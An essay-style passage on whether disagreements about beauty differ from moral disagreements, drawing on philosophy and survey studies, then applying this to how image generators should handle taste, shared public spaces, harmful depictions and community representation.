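In many disputes, it is plausible that both sides have reasoned well and one is still wrong. Two doctors, for example, can read the same ambiguous scan with equal care and reach opposite conclusions. Kölbel objects that Olivia and Felicity have all the evidence they need. They have seen the paintings and reasoned without error, yet on this view one of them still believes something false. It is hard to see what kind of fact about Matisse a person could get wrong after doing everything right.

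We can't use the example of Olivia and Felicity to choose between these replies, because each was designed to accommodate it. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have cited such cases both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. Different replies may also suit different disputes. Contextualism is most convincing for disputes about ice cream, while realism is at its most convincing when people compare Ogilby with Milton.

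### Is morality different?

Hume thought both sides of a dispute about beauty could be right. He argued that readers should forgive an ancient poem in which princesses carry water from the spring, just as they forgive the ruffs in a portrait of their ancestors. But he thought a poem was worse if the poet described cruelty without blaming it, and that a reader who is confident of a moral standard is right not to bend it to please a writer.

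One reason for the difference is that moral disputes usually affect other people. Olivia can hang a Matisse and Felicity a Picasso, and neither loses anything. But if they disagree about whether a landlord may evict a tenant for her religion, letting each act on her own view doesn't protect the tenant. This shows that some moral disputes need settling, but not that they have only one right answer. Drivers also need to agree on which side of the road to use, even though neither side is inherently correct.

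The philosopher David Enoch uses a joke to test whether people think a judgment depends on their feelings. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because there is nothing wrong with spinach apart from his dislike of it. If someone says she is glad she didn't grow up in a slave-owning society, because she might have thought slavery acceptable, nobody laughs, which suggests people take slavery to be wrong whatever anyone feels about it. The test gives mixed results for beauty. "I'm glad I don't like Picasso, because I'd have to look at his paintings" is a joke, but "I'm glad I didn't grow up on bad poetry, because I might have thought it was good" is barely funny.

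The test shows how people think about morality, and they could be wrong. J. L. Mackie argued that people project moral values onto the world and mistake them for part of it. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) points out that he thought the same account could apply to beauty, in which case neither moral nor aesthetic values would be objective.

Aesthetic and moral disagreement could also work the same way. The argument about Olivia and Felicity doesn't depend on the topic being art, so anyone who avoids its conclusion by making truth relative must explain why moral truth isn't relative too. Kölbel himself lists moral value among the possible topics of faultless disagreement. Realists can also treat the two domains alike. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism leaves room for faultless disagreement if "faultless" describes how people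 formed their beliefs. Two thoughtful people could then disagree about abortion without either being to blame, even though one of them was wrong.

Kölbel's account suggests a way to separate moral disagreement from disagreement about beauty. He argues that it makes sense to let people differ when what each should believe depends on something that varies between them. Whether someone should believe that sardines are tasty depends on their palate, so it would be crazy to require everyone to agree. The reason not to evict the tenant depends on what happens to her, which is the same whoever is judging. By this criterion, a good deal of disagreement about beauty is faultless, but much moral disagreement is not. A committed moral relativist, however, would deny that the harm to the tenant counts as a reason independently of anyone's moral outlook.

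### What ordinary people believe

Hume and Kant both appealed to common sense, and psychologists have since tested what people commonly think. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the researchers then picked five statements the student had strong views on, two of them moral, and told the student that someone else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that possibly neither of them was mistaken.

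Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true and the other person mistaken, and 1 for calling it an opinion and saying that neither person need be mistaken. In a second experiment, they instead asked 76 students whether there could be a correct answer about each statement.

| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment | Said there could be a correct answer |
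|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 | 89% |
| Morality | 2.56 | 2.60 | 53% |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 | 64% |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 | 17% |

Judging by their scores, students treated morality almost like fact and very differently from taste. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found the same pattern in two further studies, and younger people treated morality as less objective than older people did.

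The pattern is less consistent in the last column because it covers all the moral statements, not just the two chosen for each student. In the second experiment, 83% said there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday. Only 22% said so about abortion and 17% about assisted dying, no higher than the average for taste. Weaker opinions don't fully explain this, since students held some views about taste more strongly than their views on abortion and still mostly denied that those questions of taste had a correct answer. People seem to regard a moral question as objective when nearly everyone they know answers it the same way.

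#### Beauty in 19 countries

Cova, Olivola and colleagues asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, then to imagine meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. When asked who was correct, 7% said only one of the two was, 41% said both were, and 52% said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here. "Only one" was the least popular answer in every region, ranging from 5% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia.

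This is strong evidence against Kant's claim that people who call something beautiful demand agreement, at least as a description of what people say they believe. It also weakens a common argument for realism, that beauty must be objective because this best explains why everybody treats it as objective. Cova and colleagues suggest that specialists in aesthetics have mistaken their own view for common sense. In an earlier survey of philosophers, 26% of specialists in aesthetics called aesthetic value subjective, compared with 46% of other philosophers.

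The wording of the question explains part of the result. If I say I find a painting beautiful and you say you don't, we haven't contradicted each other, so people might call both statements correct for that reason alone. Cova and colleagues checked this with two smaller groups of Americans. When one speaker thought a distant tower was round and the other didn't, 70% said that only one was correct, compared with 13% for a similar exchange about a painting. When the speakers said outright that the painting was or wasn't beautiful, the figure for the painting rose only to 23%.

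In *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, Andow (2022) found opinion more divided. In a multiple-choice question about two people from different cultures who disagree about whether an object is beautiful, only 1 of 142 participants said that one was right and the other wasn't. But when the same participants rated the statement that the object either is or isn't beautiful, whatever the two people think, 17% agreed and 69% disagreed. In other studies, most people accepted that someone can experience a painting as ugly when it is in fact beautiful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such judgements can't be correct or incorrect.

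Andow's last study described a man who finds a car ugly, closes his eyes for a second, and then finds it beautiful. This time 41% of the 61 participants agreed that the car either is or isn't beautiful, and 46% disagreed. Andow suggests that people may think a judgement's correctness depends on the very specific circumstances in which it is made. It is at least as likely that most people have no settled theory, and that their answers reflect one half of Hume's puzzle or the other depending on the question.

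Hume's strongest example compares a great writer with a plainly lesser one. Goodwin and Darley's second experiment included a similar comparison, between Shakespeare and Dan Brown. Students tended to agree that Shakespeare was better, but only 25% thought there could be a correct answer. For the statement that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton, the figure was 17%. Hume would expect the Shakespeare figure to be higher, but the difference is only eight percentage points.

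What people say about taste may also differ from what their behaviour implies. Cova and colleagues accept that people might tacitly treat judgements of beauty as right or wrong, but they see no reason to assume it. When people praise someone's good taste, for instance, they may be praising the character or intelligence that a preference seems to reveal. Similarly, a person who laughs at racist jokes has bad taste even if the jokes are funny.

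### Why judge for yourself?

People take the pills a doctor recommends, but it is odd to call a Thelonious Monk recording brilliantly complex without having heard it, just because a jazz critic said so. This is puzzling if some judgements of beauty are better than others, because it would then seem sensible to adopt the experts' judgements. Sarah McGrath has argued that a similar reluctance to defer to moral experts is a problem for moral realism, because people who only wanted true moral beliefs would defer. The same reasoning would count against realism about beauty.

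Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, offers a different explanation, which lets judgements of beauty be correct or incorrect. He compares appreciating art to playing a game, where players try to win but often play for the sake of playing. Similarly, people who look at a painting try to judge it correctly, but they value the looking, interpreting and reconsidering. Someone who adopts an expert's verdict gets the right answer but skips the activity that makes the judgement worth attempting, like someone who looks up the answer to a crossword.

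Nguyen separates the requirement to experience a work before judging it from the requirement to reach the judgement by one's own efforts. He imagines Brandon, who visits museums only with an audio guide. Brandon looks at each painting, finds every detail the guide mentions and accepts its verdict only once he can see what it means. He has experienced the works, and his judgements are reliable, but he never decides for himself what to look at or what to make of it.

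Kate, by contrast, thinks hard about every film she sees but sometimes judges films she hasn't seen by the director's earlier work. Nguyen would trust Brandon's particular judgements more than some of Kate's, so Brandon would be better off if correct judgements were all that mattered. But Nguyen thinks Kate has a much richer life with art.

Critics of this account reply that the comparison with games is unnecessary. They argue that a person who wants to appreciate a painting has to look at it and think about it, just as a person who wants to enjoy a meal has to eat it. People therefore have a reason to look and think even if they don't adopt correctness as a goal. The objection is reasonable, but most of Nguyen's conclusion still holds, because an expert can't appreciate a painting on someone else's behalf.

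The account also doesn't require people to ignore experts. Someone can choose a film on a critic's recommendation and still decide for themselves, after watching it, whether it was good.

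## Should disagreement about beauty be treated differently from disagreement about values?

Two people who disagree about whether a lighthouse looks better in orange or in grey can each have their own picture. Two people who disagree about whether an image generator should produce racist caricatures can't settle the matter that way, because the caricatures affect people who never asked for them. This suggests that developers can leave disputes about beauty open, while they have to settle at least some disputes about values. The argument has three premises:

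1. Developers can usually serve taste person by person.
2. A picture that one user likes rarely wrongs anybody else.
3. When both of these hold, nobody has to make a common decision about whose taste to follow.

The argument doesn't require faultless disagreement, because a realist who thinks Olivia is wrong about Matisse can still agree that she may hang whatever she likes in her living room.

The argument also applies beyond beauty. A chatbot can write a Catholic grace for one family and a Jewish blessing for another, although the two families disagree about religion. So if the argument works, it separates choices that affect only the person who makes them from choices that affect other people. Most disputes about pictures, though not all, seem to be about the first kind.

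### Do people disagree more about values?

A simpler reason for treating the two differently would be that people disagree much more about one than the other, but the published figures can't show whether they do. Ali and colleagues had people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, and found that ratings varied in 85.3% of cases. That figure can't be compared with the agreement scores for pictures, such as 0.85 for faces and 0.31 for artworks, because they measure different things.

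In the chatbot study, a reply counted as disputed if any two people gave it different scores on a five-point scale. Each reply had 3.1 raters on average. Suppose three people rate a reply, and each gives it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. They would disagree on 84% of such replies, even though every score is within one point of the middle. Three people scoring at random would disagree on 96%. The figure also rises with the number of raters. With 15 people per item, as in PAMELA's dataset, even people who scored like the first group would disagree on practically everything.

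Mean-minus-one agreement measures whether people's ratings rise and fall together from one picture to the next. If Ben always scores a picture one point below Anna, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they differ on every picture.

Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is a little easier to compare. Ali and colleagues report alphas of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. That is close to the correlation of 0.40 between two people's beauty ratings in Brielmann and Pelli's study. But if one rater scores everything lower than another, alpha counts the gap as disagreement and a correlation does not. Both measures also depend on which items the researchers chose. A fair comparison would need the same people to rate the same pictures for beauty and for harm, on the same scale, twice, a week apart.

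Even if people clearly disagreed more about beauty than about values, or the reverse, that wouldn't show how to treat either kind of disagreement. People disagree widely about ice cream without needing a vote, and a country may need a law against evicting tenants for their religion even if nearly everyone already opposes such evictions.

### When one design has to serve everyone

The first premise fails when many people have to share one result. For Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, the shared result was public space. They spent two years working with 30 community organisations in Montreal, whose members named 634 things that matter in a street, park or square. Through workshops and interviews, the participants reduced these to six criteria:

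- accessibility, such as ramps and clear signs
- safety from crime, hazards and harassment
- comfort, such as seats and shade
- invitingness, meaning features that encourage people to enter and stay
- inclusivity, such as support for cultural and religious needs
- diversity of people and uses

Eighteen participants then compared pairs of generated images of public spaces. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria and moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The finished dataset has 37,710 comparisons.

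Mushkani and colleagues used these judgements to tune Stable Diffusion XL with a method that requires a single winner for each pair of images. When the criteria favoured different images, they chose the winner by majority vote across the criteria. An image that won on comfort and invitingness but lost on accessibility therefore counted as the better one.

Participants later compared the tuned model's images with the original model's. They preferred the tuned model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. These add up to 2,100. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) also gives this total, but the earlier paper says 2,200. Participants preferred the tuned model in 70% of the non-neutral judgements, but in only a third of all judgements.

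Mushkani and colleagues take the neutral judgements partly as a sign that the community's values are varied and often ambiguous, but they also suggest that some changes were too subtle to see. The second explanation has better support. Images made from human-written prompts drew fewer neutral judgements than images made from prompts written by GPT-4o, which suggests that neutrality depended a good deal on how distinct the images were. Neutral judgements were also more common for inclusivity and diversity, which are harder to see in a picture than a bench is. A neutral vote means that one person saw no winner. To show that residents want different things, researchers would need several residents to reach opposite verdicts on the same pair.

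Mushkani's later work treats neutral votes as a "governance signal", a reason to discuss a design further instead of forcing the votes into a score. This is sensible if people are torn between two designs, but if they can't tell the two images apart, better images would help more than further discussion.

The majority vote among criteria is a more serious problem, because the six criteria aren't all matters of taste. If the only way into a square is a flight of steps, a person in a wheelchair can't get in, however inviting the steps look. Two wins on comfort and invitingness shouldn't outweigh that. It would make more sense to require step-free access first and then use the averaging rules described earlier, which are well suited to finding a compromise on colour, planting and style.

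Discussion can also narrow the differences before anyone votes. In Mushkani's other studies of Montreal streets, which had 12 and 28 participants, people agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about inclusivity. Talking in small groups brought them closer on some criteria but didn't end the disagreement. Image generators could help at this stage by showing a group several different designs for the same square, even though the city can build only one.

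### Pictures that affect other people

The second premise, that a picture one user likes rarely wrongs anybody else, is plausible for pictures of lighthouses. It is much less plausible for the pictures studied in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). The paper's dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images generated from prompts such as "muslim drinking" and "Police brutality". The images came from a contest to provoke unsafe output, and the researchers favoured those on which a panel of trained safety raters had disagreed.

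The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. About 32 people rated each image twice on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. This must be partly because disputed images were chosen.

Differences between groups were statistically significant but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for someone aged 18 to 27 compared with someone aged 44 or over. So most disagreement about harm, like most disagreement about beauty, is between people in the same group. When people judged how others would react, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White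 raters. Similarly, Leder and colleagues found that people agreed more about faces and paintings when they rated on behalf of others.

Narrower groups sometimes agreed more among themselves. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another 39% more than with everyone else, compared with 4% for women as a whole. But agreement across the dataset was so low that even members of the most cohesive group may have disagreed a good deal.

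Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on a particular image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person safety panels drawn either from one group or from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else usually passed. A company that used only one kind of panel wouldn't know which images it had missed.

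The trained safety raters and two automatic safety classifiers all passed 307 of those 450 images. Compared with the 637 recruits, they missed many cases of bias and fewer of sexual imagery. Part of this gap arises because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each recruit's two harm scores. The rest could reflect the trained raters' backgrounds or their training, but the researchers can't separate these because they had no demographic information about those raters.

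A developer can't resolve this kind of disagreement by giving each user what they find acceptable. The person who asks for a demeaning picture of Muslims probably doesn't mind it, and the people it demeans aren't the ones using the generator. Somebody has to decide for everyone whether the generator should make it. But DIVE's images came from deliberate attempts to cause trouble, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary pictures wrong anyone. The premise that pictures rarely wrong anyone still holds for most landscapes and living rooms.

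### A group's say over how it looks

A picture can also misrepresent people without being offensive enough for a safety filter to catch. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt to let the communities depicted set the standard for how they are represented. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States.

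Each organisation had already collected 400 photographs, each with a description, that show its members as they wish to be seen. The researchers used some of these descriptions as prompts for three image generators. One designated lead from each organisation then rated the resulting pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. The target was 300 ratings, though one organisation supplied fewer. The researchers then trained a small vision-language model on each lead's ratings to make a "Community Scorer".

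The leads rated pictures on what they showed, not on beauty or even accuracy. The lead for the blind and partially sighted community would rate a picture highly if it showed a learner with their hands on an assistive device, studying alongside sighted classmates in a Kenyan classroom, even if the generator had drawn the device imperfectly.

To test the scorers, the researchers generated 90 to 120 new pictures per community from simpler prompts and had the same leads rate them. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each automatic score and the lead's ratings.

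| Scorer | Blind and partially sighted, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, trained on general preferences | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore, match to the prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Same model without community training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead rank two pictures in the same order about 75% of the time, and 0.22 means about 61%. HPSv2 was a poor guide to how these communities want to appear.

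The Community Scorers clearly beat the same model without community training. They also did better than LLaVAScore, the strongest standard metric, for all three communities, but none of those differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The scorers were more clearly useful as filters. The model without community training kept at least 95% of the pictures that the leads rated poor. The Community Scorers kept only 20% to 50% of those, and still kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. But they may miss the worst pictures. The researchers tried to spare the leads from images that erased the disability or gave a person with dwarfism pointed ears, so the scorers learned little about such images.

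#### Can one person speak for a community?

Earlier sections criticised datasets that hide disagreement, and a dataset with one rater per community hides all disagreement within each community. The researchers can reasonably defend this choice because they treat each community's lead, who does the rating, as a representative with authority to speak for the group, not as a sample of its members' tastes. The Kenyan organisation for blind and partially sighted people represents more than 3,000 learners. Before rating anything, its lead spent three months on workshops and field trips and consulted more than 50 members about which photographs to use. This lead has a better claim to speak for those learners than a group of paid strangers voting would.

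But the consultation was about real photographs, and only the lead rated the generated pictures. Another member who had attended every workshop might have rated them differently, and the study can't show by how much. The test has the same limit because it measures whether a scorer can predict the ratings of the person it learned from. The researchers attribute one weaker result for the blind and partially sighted community to more varied preferences within it, but one person's ratings can't show how much members differ.

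That community's lead also rated some pictures again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers looked at examples of changed ratings and concluded that the lead had mostly become better at spotting errors, such as a blindfold the lead had missed in the first round. This is plausible, but it means the first ratings, which trained the scorer, were less careful than the lead would now want. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24 on the same measure.

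An easy improvement would be to have five or ten other members rate a few dozen of the same pictures. If they mostly agreed with the lead, there would be stronger evidence that the scorer represents the community. If they didn't, the organisation could discuss the disputed pictures and still let its lead decide.

### Should a model match people's taste at all?

The third premise is that nobody has to make a common decision when developers can serve people separately and no one else is affected. In practice, developers still choose a generator's default look for prompts that don't specify one. Tuning that default to what most people like is a common decision, and there are two arguments that it could be a bad one even for the people it is meant to please.

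Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that full alignment with human taste is undesirable. Writers on the "value alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, mostly have moral values in mind, but Helliwell points out that the problem as usually stated covers every human value, including aesthetic ones. She defends a moderate position, taken from the philosopher Martin Peterson, that AI should align with some human values but not with all of them all of the time.

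In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell and her hosts discuss Van Gogh, whose work many people dismissed but later generations loved. A system that gave people exactly what they currently like would leave no room for another artist like him. She also thinks AI might produce aesthetic values that nobody yet recognises. Her closest current example is the extra fingers and misplaced features in some generated images, which certain artists find interesting because a human wouldn't make those mistakes.

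This argument counts against personalisation as much as against a common default. A model that has learned Anna's taste perfectly is even less likely than one with a common default to show her something she hasn't yet learned to like.

The Van Gogh example shows that popular taste can be wrong about a painting, or at least can change, but not that a model will make good paintings by ignoring popular taste. Plenty of work that people disliked in 1890 has never found an audience. The extra fingers are also valuable only to someone who wants them, and they are a defect for a person who needs a portrait.

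The argument also doesn't separate beauty from values by itself, because people can be wrong about morality too. Peterson argues for moderate alignment partly because people are often poor judges of what is good for them. Beauty and values differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Someone who dislikes an experimental picture can delete it, while an AI system that experiments with moral values could do lasting damage. Helliwell agrees that aesthetic misalignment is less serious than moral misalignment, but adds that the two can overlap.

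#### Value capture and reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues raise two further objections to tuning for general taste. They call the first value capture. A developer who wants to make good pictures adopts a reward score as a stand-in, but over time starts aiming for high scores instead and disregards qualities that the score leaves out. HPSv3's low scores for many real paintings give this objection some support.

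The second is "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the model when the model should adapt to them. Guo and colleagues argue that repeatedly giving a polished picture to someone who asks for a harsh, ugly one implies that the request was a mistake. This pressures people with unusual tastes to want what the majority wants. The researchers compare such a generator to a machine that sorts pineapples by the most popular flavour and throws away the sour ones, even when a customer has ordered one.

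They add that ugliness often has a moral purpose. The Dadaists used it to attack the absurdity of the First World War, and a generator that makes every scene attractive is a poor tool for such criticism. So a decision that looks purely aesthetic can restrict what people can say about politics or war.

The experiments show that some models override requests, but not that users change their taste in response. The closest evidence comes from a few studies suggesting that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, but those studies didn't isolate the effect of tuning. To test for reversed alignment, researchers could give one group a heavily tuned generator and another the untuned version for several months, then compare how each group's ratings of human-made art changed.

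#### Popular defaults and house styles

One reply is that a popular default is reasonable as long as people can override it. Someone who types "a lighthouse at dusk" has to get some lighthouse, and without other information about that person, one that most people like is a good choice. Guo and colleagues mainly object to defaults that people can't override. They argue that a model can follow unusual requests without making worse conventional pictures, and cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as models that do both well.

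That makes an override easy to provide, but it helps only people who know it exists and can put their preferences into words. ViPer acknowledges that some people can't describe what they want. A default grid of four pictures in different styles is easier for these users, because they can recognise something they like without naming it.

Another reply is that companies are entitled to their own taste. Magazines and film studios have house styles, and people don't generally expect them to cater equally to every reader or viewer. Krea makes a similar case for its opinionated model.

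This reply is convincing when users can choose among several models. It is weaker when one company's generator is built into software people have to use at work, because they can't easily switch. A company with a house style should say so instead of presenting it as "human preference".

### A rule for each case

These cases differ mainly in who has to live with the result, so one rule for all aesthetic disagreement would be a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar view about AI in general. They argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people with a stake in it have negotiated, instead of the preferences of one user, one developer or humanity as a whole. For pictures, that suggests the following division:

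| Case | Whose judgement should count most | How to handle disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | The user | Follow the request, and offer variety where it leaves room |
| Shared space | Everyone who will use the space | Meet basic needs first, then look for a compromise |
| Depiction of a group | Members of the group | Let them set the defaults, and reserve refusals for serious harm |
| Curation of training data | No single group | Keep styles that people disagree about |

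Private use doesn't require negotiation over taste, because nobody else has a stake in the result. If Anna asks for clashing colours in her laptop wallpaper, the model should provide them, regardless of what a reward model predicts. A personal profile can fill in preferences she doesn't state, provided she can switch it off. The usual limits on harmful content still apply.

In a shared space, the people affected should decide which requirements come before taste. On matters of taste, a compromise is usually best, as with the hospital mural. The city should also keep the individual votes, so residents can see who was unhappy with the result and raise the matter again when the square is next due for renovation.

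Depictions of a group are the hardest case, because members can disagree with their own organisations. The three disability organisations mostly want pictures of people who are active, skilled and included, but a blind artist might want to show blindness as lonely. A generator that blocked every picture a Community Scorer scored low would stop her from depicting her own life. The scorer is better suited to choosing what appears when someone types only "a blind person", or to ranking pictures for a textbook. An explicit request should normally override it unless the picture would do serious harm. A panel as varied as DIVE's is better for judging that harm than a few trained raters from similar backgrounds.

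Developers should be most cautious about taste when choosing training data, because every user depends on the same collection and no setting can fully restore what it lacks. A developer can narrow a broad model later, but a user can't get abstract paintings from a model trained on hardly any. Filters at this stage should therefore remove unsafe, broken and duplicated images and leave most decisions about taste to tuning, where they are easier to reverse. If a developer has to discard more images to save computing time, keeping the best of each style loses less than applying one cut-off to all of them. Somebody still has to define the styles and judge which images are best in each, so the developer should publish who did this.
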